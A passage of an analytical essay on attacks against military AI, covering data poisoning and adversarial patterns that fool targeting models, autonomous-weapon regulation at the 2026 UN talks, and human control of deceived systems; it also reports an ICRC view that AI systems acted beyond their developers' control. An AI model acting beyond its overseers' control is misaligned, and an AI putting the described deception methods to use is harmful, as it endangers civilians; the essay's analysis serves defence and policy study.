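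The labels in the table are judgements, without percentages. Two yes-or-no questions always produce four futures, whether or not they turn out to be the important questions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025), prepared for a workshop on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), also starts from two uncertainties, but they are how far states will integrate AI into nuclear command and what international rules will exist. Both choices of uncertainties are reasonable, but they draw attention to different dangers.

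### A new danger or a familiar one?

Kunertova argues that military AI brings no new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, although attacks can have larger consequences. Saltini, by contrast, argues that AI is vulnerable to cyberattack in ways that traditional military platforms are not. RAND wants governments to treat attacks on AI as a risk to strategic stability, rather than only as a technical problem of cybersecurity or AI assurance.

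The disagreement comes partly from what each writer counts as counter-AI. The experts Kunertova consulted thought an enemy would most likely blind surveillance sensors, spread misinformation that confuses the algorithms, damage undersea cables or spy on suppliers' laboratories. Only the misinformation depends on how a model works. The other three look familiar because they would also hurt a force that had no AI.

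Attacks on the model itself fit Saltini's claim less well. Deceiving sensors is much older than AI, but access controls and software updates meant to keep out hackers will not stop a painted pattern. People also cannot judge the pattern's effect by eye as they often can with an ordinary decoy. Saltini is therefore right about these attacks, though she acknowledges that ransomware and attempts to overload a system threaten ordinary computers too.

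The consequences can also be harder to contain than those of a jammer, which has a limited range, because false data can spread wherever people copy it. Homeland Security Newswire gives the example of a state that poisons data only to fool a targeting system but ends up causing economic losses or harming civilians. The victim might respond to that damage without knowing that the attacker intended much less.

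The two studies agree more about how governments should respond than their language suggests. Kunertova accepts that attacks on AI essential to a unit's operations may justify a stronger response than an ordinary exchange of cyberattacks. Armed forces seem to need separate methods for detecting attacks on models and repairing the damage, but they can judge an attack's severity by its effects, as with any other weapon.

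### Backups, warnings and crisis channels

Fallback systems are the most convincing remedy in either study because they help whether an enemy or a fault caused the problem. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes how, on 9 November 1979, American air-defence aircraft took off after someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile-attack scenario beyond the headquarters of North American Aerospace Defense Command. Built-in checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status. To prevent a disaster, the checks only had to establish that no missiles were coming, and the cause of the warning could be investigated later.

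A backup can provide such a check only if it is independent. In a scenario from Eurasia Review, one AI assistant summarises an event from an exercise, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to recommend action. An officer would see three consistent reports, all based on one fictional event. RAND's *Implications of the future information environment for the UK's nuclear strategy* (2026) recommends tools for verifying information and comparing sources. For missile warning, one such source could be a radar whose data do not pass through the suspect software.

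Kunertova advises NATO to rehearse backup ways of sending information instead of duplicating every procedure digitally. Drones or balloons could relay messages if an enemy disabled ground stations. Saltini recommends keeping the ability to return to manual control. But staff who rarely work without AI may lose the skill to do so, and an enemy might attack the AI simply to force them to work more slowly.

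RAND also recommends that allies share information about incidents and review serious ones afterwards. If three countries' detectors fail within an hour of the same update, the update is an obvious possible cause, though investigators must still find out whether someone tampered with it. Reviews would come too late to help in the crisis that prompted them, but over time they would show how often systems fail for ordinary reasons, which officials need to know to judge how suspicious a new failure is. The main obstacle to this cooperation is secrecy.

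The studies differ more on red lines. RAND calls for clear red lines and response options. Kunertova wants allies to agree on thresholds among themselves while leaving adversaries unsure of the details. The allies have much to settle. She asks, for example, whether poisoning an adversary's data would count as an offensive cyber operation.

A clear red line seems better for systems that warn of nuclear attack, because an enemy can't avoid a line it doesn't know about. Ambiguity may suit less critical systems, where a precise line could invite attacks just short of it. A workable line would also be defined by an effect, such as the loss of missile warning, because a ban on "attacking AI" would cover everything from painting a lorry to hacking a command centre. But a government that publicly promises to retaliate may feel bound to do so after a malfunction, so it should first require an independent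 source to confirm the attack.

The same caution applies to Kunertova's proposal to delegate authority in advance so that commanders can respond quickly. Letting them switch to a backup or jam incoming drones carries little risk of escalation, but letting them strike the suspected attacker would remove the time needed to find out whether there had been an attack at all.

RAND also recommends communication channels with adversaries. A government could use one to ask whether a rival caused a failure, but a denial would reveal little. If an innocent state always denies an attack and a guilty one denies it 95% of the time, a denial lowers a 50% suspicion only to 49%.

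A channel is more useful for explaining one's own actions. In the invented crisis, B could tell A that it had moved its launchers only because a warning system had failed. But B would be admitting to a possible attacker that it was partly blind. The two states could agree in peacetime on a standard message that reports a technical fault without identifying the system. B would reveal less by sending it, but A would have less reason to believe it.

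## The debate over autonomous weapons and force multiplication

An autonomous weapon can use force without a person checking what its sensors have detected. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that once a person has switched such a weapon on, it compares its sensor readings with a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes whatever matches. Landmines and some missile defence systems fit this description, and neither needs AI.

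Armed forces now use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with a person watching who can stop them. The dispute is about using them more widely, particularly when they rely on machine-learning models to recognise targets.

### The case against weapons that an enemy can fool

The ICRC considers AI systems particularly likely to fail when opponents try to deceive or manipulate them. In its legal paper, it argues that hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures make autonomous weapons "inherently less reliable" in war than in peacetime. A weapon that avoids hitting civilian lorries on a test range may hit them once an enemy interferes with its sensors.

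Someone who activates an autonomous weapon, unlike someone who fires a rifle at a chosen target, usually cannot tell what it will strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC therefore says users must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, wherever and whenever the weapon is active. To do that, they must understand how it might react to an adversarial attack or a decoy. In the ICRC's view, users who activate the weapon without understanding it well enough are firing blind, which the law forbids.

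The ICRC asks users to account only for what they can reasonably foresee. Without that limit, this standard could rule out any learned detector facing a capable enemy, because nobody can list all the patterns that might mislead it. The ICRC compares the problem to guided bombs, whose users should know that an enemy can fake satellite signals or block a laser with smoke. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because the effect of smoke on a laser is well known, whereas a new pattern of stripes might do nothing to a detector or might make it mistake a bus for a tank.

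Users may not find out that an enemy has fooled the weapon, because a deceived model can assign as much confidence to a wrong answer as to a right one. When deceived, the Go program KataGo often predicted an almost certain win until one move before it lost its stones. If a drone destroys itself when it strikes, its owner may never learn what it hit.

According to the ICRC, sensors on weapons that target people may barely distinguish a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands from one who is about to shoot. Counter-AI could make this worse. If soldiers learn that raised hands stop the weapon, some may fake surrender, which is illegal. The weapon's owners would then be tempted to retrain it to ignore the gesture, which would put people who really were surrendering in greater danger.

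After the UN talks in November 2026, the ICRC's legal director, Cordula Droege, said the organization does not want to ban every autonomous weapon, but called machines targeting people a moral line that nobody should cross, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026). The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects users cannot adequately predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and would face limits on where and for how long they operate.

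### The case for onboard autonomy

Supporters reply that people are deceived too. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could avoid the human tendency to fit new information to existing expectations. He gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Its crew believed a fighter was diving towards them, although the ship's radar data showed the aircraft climbing. In 2018, the United States also told the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that more accurate automatic identification of targets could reduce harm to civilians.

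The Vincennes case shows that people can misread correct data under stress. It is weaker evidence that a machine would do better when an enemy is falsifying the data. To compare people and machines fairly, researchers would have to show pilots and models the same footage, containing decoys and patterns, and count the mistakes each made. None of the trials described earlier did this. The result would probably depend on the trick, since a printed patch can fool a model without fooling a person, while a good model might reject an inflatable aircraft that a tired analyst would accept.

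A second argument is that jamming makes onboard autonomy necessary, because a drone that loses its pilot's signal is otherwise useless. Qubit describes drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine on which AI takes over for the final approach. But if a pilot has already chosen the target and the drone only locks on to it, the ICRC doesn't count the drone as an autonomous weapon. Jamming is therefore a strong argument for letting software steer a drone to a chosen target. It justifies letting software choose the target only when the drone has to search for one after its link fails. Ukraine, which has as much reason as any country to want drones that resist jamming, was among the states that supported or would accept new rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

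Supporters also point out that engineers can update software much faster than they can replace a missile. US Central Command took this view when it planned to let its own staff retrain models against new disguises. Updates help against a known trick, but someone first has to notice a failure, and by then it may have killed civilians. The military can stop using the weapons until the update is ready, but that gives the enemy much of what it wanted. Each update also makes the weapon different from the version that testers approved.

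Russia and the United States, among others, argue that existing law is sufficient. Whether the law is sufficient is a separate question from whether the weapons are reliable. A government could accept everything the ICRC says about deception and still see no need for a treaty, particularly since the ICRC bases much of its argument on existing law.

### What the UN conference decided

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements that a new instrument might contain, according to a UN transcript.

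The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft that the experts considered in August. The draft prohibited autonomous weapons when users could not anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also called for predictable and reliable target selection, and for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". The ICRC's description of the testing requirement doesn't mention enemy deception, whereas the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires tests that include possible enemy action. Without such a requirement, a state could test a weapon in rain, dust and darkness but never test whether an enemy could fool it.

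The experts also disagreed about simulations. According to a UN transcript, Australia wanted the text to call for "realistic" simulations, which it said would give users confidence in a weapon. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty, warned against basing tests on simulations. The desert trial with the Jeep supports that caution, since the printed patches worked much less well than the digital versions had.

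Australia accepted one of the draft prohibitions on the understanding that a future treaty would spell out how the prohibition would work, including exceptions for countermeasures. An exception could make sense because engineers may need a banned weapon to practise on when learning how to fool it. But a state might use the exception to keep a banned weapon while claiming that it was only studying defences.

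The conference opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, and about 100 states supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that several formal meetings had to be cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure.

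Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the states compromised on a two-year mandate for government experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate one. According to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026), the ICRC also saw the matter as urgent because AI systems had shown during 2026 that they could act beyond the control of their developers, testers and users.

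The experts therefore have until 2028 to settle questions that are important when weapons can be deceived. The August draft dropped an earlier rule restricting the weapons to targets that are military by nature, and it did not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC wants both the restriction and the ban included.

### Twenty drones with the same weakness

Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly for force multiplication, which means getting more military effect from the same number of people. Twenty drones need twenty pilots if each pilot flies one, but one person might launch all twenty if software finds the targets. However, an enemy who learned how to fool one drone might then fool them all.

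Suppose each of the twenty drones has a 70% chance of hitting its target, so they average 14 hits. The enemy then introduces a countermeasure. If it works like a net, catching some drones and missing others, it might have an independent 20% chance of stopping each drone. Each drone's chance of a hit then falls to 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, and the average falls to 11.2 hits.

Now suppose the countermeasure is a pattern that exploits a flaw in the drones' shared model. It has a 20% chance of stopping every drone and an 80% chance of stopping none. The average number of drones that get through is again 11.2 (0.8 × 14), but the chance that the whole raid fails is now about one in five, compared with about one in 14 million when the countermeasure stops drones independently.

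The force could instead use two different models, each in ten of the drones. If each model has its own 20% chance of failing, the average remains 11.2. The table gives the chance of each result.

| Result | No countermeasure | Drones stopped independently | One shared flaw | Two models, separate flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hits at all | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 20% | 4% |
| At least 5 hits | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 80% | 94% |
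| At least 10 hits | 98% | 78% | 79% | 64% |
| At least 14 hits | 61% | 15% | 49% | 39% |

The three countermeasures have the same effect on average, but the raid's chance of success depends on how many hits it needs. If it needs five hits to sink a ship, the shared flaw is by far the worst of the three for the attacker. If it needs 14 hits to open a gap in the enemy's air defences, a shared flaw is much better for the attacker than independent losses, because all twenty drones get through whenever the pattern fails.

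Increasing the raid to 25 drones brings the average back to 14 hits in every case, but the shared flaw still creates a 20% chance of total failure, however many drones take part.

The commander could send five drones first and watch what happens. If the pattern does not work, the chance that all five miss is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Five misses would make it about 99% likely that the pattern had worked, and the commander could save the other fifteen. However, the first wave would warn the enemy, and the commander would need some way to see the results.

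Real flaws are rarely this absolute. Drones approach from different heights and angles, so a real pattern would probably stop only some of them. The outcome would then fall somewhere between drones failing independently and all of them failing together.

Shared flaws also change the risk to civilians. If each of twenty drones has an independent 1% chance of striking a civilian vehicle, there is an 18% chance that at least one will, but more than two rarely will. If instead there is a 1% chance that their shared model mistakes a common type of bus for a missile launcher, a raid is much less likely to harm civilians, but all twenty drones could strike buses. Both cases average 0.2 civilian vehicles struck per raid, so tests that report only an average error rate would miss the risk of many being struck at once.

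### What variety and human backup cost

Dividing the drones between two models cuts the risk of total failure from 20% to 4%, but only if the models' flaws are unrelated. If a pattern that fools one model has a 60% chance of fooling the other, the risk is 12%. To get the full benefit, the force would probably need different training data or a different kind of sensor for the second model, as with the "battle reserve" models that the National Academies suggested.

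Using two models leaves less time to test each one. If testers have time for 300 trials and divide them equally, each model gets 150. Even if neither fails, the testers can say only that each model's failure rate is probably below 2%, instead of 1%. The second model may also be worse. If its drones hit only half the time, the average number of hits falls from 11.2 to 9.6. Commanders who need many hits would have another reason to prefer a single model, because using two makes it less likely that nearly all the drones work on the same day.

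Human pilots could provide a different kind of backup. Suppose four pilots are ready to fly one drone each by radio if the model fails. If they always notice in time and their links work, the chance of total failure falls from about 20% to about 0.16% (0.2 × 0.3⁴). But they would raise the average only from 11.2 to about 11.8 hits, and four drones cannot sink a ship that takes five hits. A full backup would need twenty pilots, which would cancel the saving in people.

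The enemy can also attack the backup. It might, for example, jam the pilots' link at the same time as it lays out patterned sheets. If there is only a 50% chance that the pilots notice the failure and have a working link, the chance of total failure is about 10%.

### Can a weaker force level the odds?

The essay in The Forge on Australia's options and 張's article in Taiwan's naval journal both recommend that countries attack a rival's AI when they cannot match its spending. In the twenty-drone example, the countermeasure saves 2.8 targets per raid on average. If each target is worth $1 million and the countermeasure costs $5 million to develop, it should pay for itself by the second raid.

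But the attacker can restore its average by sending five more drones. If each costs $10,000, that adds $50,000 to a raid, and the attacker could do this 100 times before matching the defender's spending. The countermeasure is worth having, but it does not make the two sides equal. These prices are invented, and the result would change if the attacker had few drones or each one cost millions. A shared flaw also gives the weaker side a one-in-five chance of ruining an important raid, and sending more drones does not remove that chance.

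The strongest support for the idea comes from crude methods. The Marines who fooled DARPA's detector used a cardboard box, and Russia tried to protect bombers with old tyres. A poor army can afford these methods and loses little if they fail, but it can less easily afford the intelligence work and engineering behind an optimised pattern, especially if it has to repeat them after every update to the target model. A rich opponent can also retrain its models faster and use the same tricks.

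A weaker force may even be the more vulnerable side. If it can't develop its own models, it will probably rely on commercial products or models that anyone can download, and its enemy can practise attacking the same ones. A force that uses hardly any AI avoids this problem but gives up AI's advantages. Counter-AI therefore seems most useful to a small force that is hiding a few valuable things for a short time, and much less useful as a permanent substitute for matching a rival's strength.

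### What a deceived operator can see

Three days after the UN conference, the ICRC's president took the demand for human control to the UN Security Council. Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, says that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. How much that control protects civilians depends on what the person in charge can see.

Suppose an enemy has confused a detector so badly that only 50 of the 100 missile launchers it reports are real. If the operator sees only a label and a confidence score for each one, the real and false reports look alike. The operator can approve them all and order 50 mistaken strikes, or reject them all and lose the use of the weapon. A human makes the decision, but without the information needed to correct the model.

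With the original pictures, the operator might reject 80% of the false launchers and 10% of the real ones, leaving 45 correct strikes and ten mistaken ones. That is a great improvement, although ten mistaken strikes could still kill many people. These figures assume that the trick fools only the model, as a printed patch usually does. A realistic dummy could fool the operator too, and most people cannot read a radar image well enough to overrule the software.

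Pictures of reported targets also don't help an operator find what the model missed, which may include civilians as well as hidden tanks. The laws of war forbid an attack that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military advantage, so a commander has to know who is near the target. If the software misses a bus parked behind a launcher, and the operator sees only a close-up of the launcher, the operator may approve a strike that nobody who knew about the bus would have approved.

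Force multiplication makes careful checking harder. If twenty drones each report a target within the same minute, one operator has three seconds to check each target, while twenty operators would have a minute each. An army can use the time autonomy saves to reduce its staff or to check targets more carefully, but the more it uses for one, the less it has for the other.

A good check needs a source that the enemy has not corrupted. In the incident with the Chinese ship, officials stopped the boarding after they looked into how the report had been written. Approving the finished report again would not have helped. A drone strike might be checked with a second sensor, or by an analyst who watches the whole scene without the model's labels.

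Jamming can remove even this kind of control, which leaves only the limits that people set before launch. Some of these limits withstand deception better than others. A rule that the weapon may attack only tanks depends on the model's ability to recognise a tank, which adversarial patterns are designed to disrupt. A boundary on a map doesn't depend on the model, but it may depend on satellite navigation, which an enemy can spoof. A timer is harder to fool. A drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour and shuts down after five minutes cannot get more than about five kilometres from its launch point, even if its model mistakes something else for a tank.

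A deceived drone cannot kill civilians if there are none within that distance. The ICRC's proposed limits on place and duration are therefore a more convincing protection against counter-AI than its restriction to military targets, though that restriction still helps against ordinary mistakes. The limits on place and duration also make the weapon useless in towns, where soldiers often hide their launchers.

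### Who is responsible for the strike

Suppose army A sends autonomous drones against army B's missile launchers. B has covered its vehicles with patterned sheets that make A's detector report launchers in the wrong places, and one drone destroys a civilian bus.

In *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomes a statement in the draft UN text that responsibility cannot pass to machines. The ICRC likewise insists that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks remain accountable for judging whether they are lawful. But its paper leaves aside the harder question of how to hold users to account when something goes wrong.

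A's commander is the obvious person to investigate. If earlier drones had made the same mistake and the commander launched more without finding out why, the case for blame is strong. In that case, the attack was probably indiscriminate by the ICRC's reasoning, because the commander could foresee that the weapon might hit civilian vehicles. If the drone had passed demanding tests and nobody had seen such a pattern before, the commander may have made an honest and reasonable mistake. Criminal courts normally require proof of a guilty state of mind, and they have differed over whether recklessness is enough.

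Some governments think new rules should close a gap here. Existing law places duties on states and individuals, but a strike could result from many small decisions, none of them criminal. One engineer may have chosen the training pictures, another may have approved a rushed update, and a testing office may have used a weak red team. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do and liable for compensation when they violate the rules. This helps the victims if the strike was unlawful, but if it was a reasonable mistake, A might not have to pay them anything.

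B may be responsible too. The protocol allows camouflage and decoys, so B can lawfully hide its launchers from a detector. But it also requires B to protect civilians under its control as far as feasible. If B's engineers knew that the sheets would make drones attack passing traffic, B should have kept the sheets and the traffic apart. Putting the pattern on a bus to draw an attack would be far worse. Even then, under the protocol, one side's violation does not release the other from its duties towards civilians.

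The law is less clear about patterns that only a machine misreads. An army may not pretend to have protected status to kill its enemies, for example by painting a red cross on a lorry full of soldiers and opening fire from it. Suppose the lorry carries a pattern that looks like ordinary camouflage to people but makes a drone's model classify it as an ambulance. The 1977 text does not specify whether deceiving software counts as pretending to have protected status. If courts decided that it did not, armies would have an incentive to use such patterns, and their opponents would have a reason to stop trusting a model that reported an ambulance.

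To settle most of these questions, investigators would need the drone's images, the version of its model, its settings at launch and the test results the commander had seen. Under the August draft of the UN text, autonomous weapons should be traceable, which could make such records easier to obtain. But a drone that explodes on its target destroys any data it hasn't transmitted, and the jamming that made autonomy attractive may also prevent it from transmitting.
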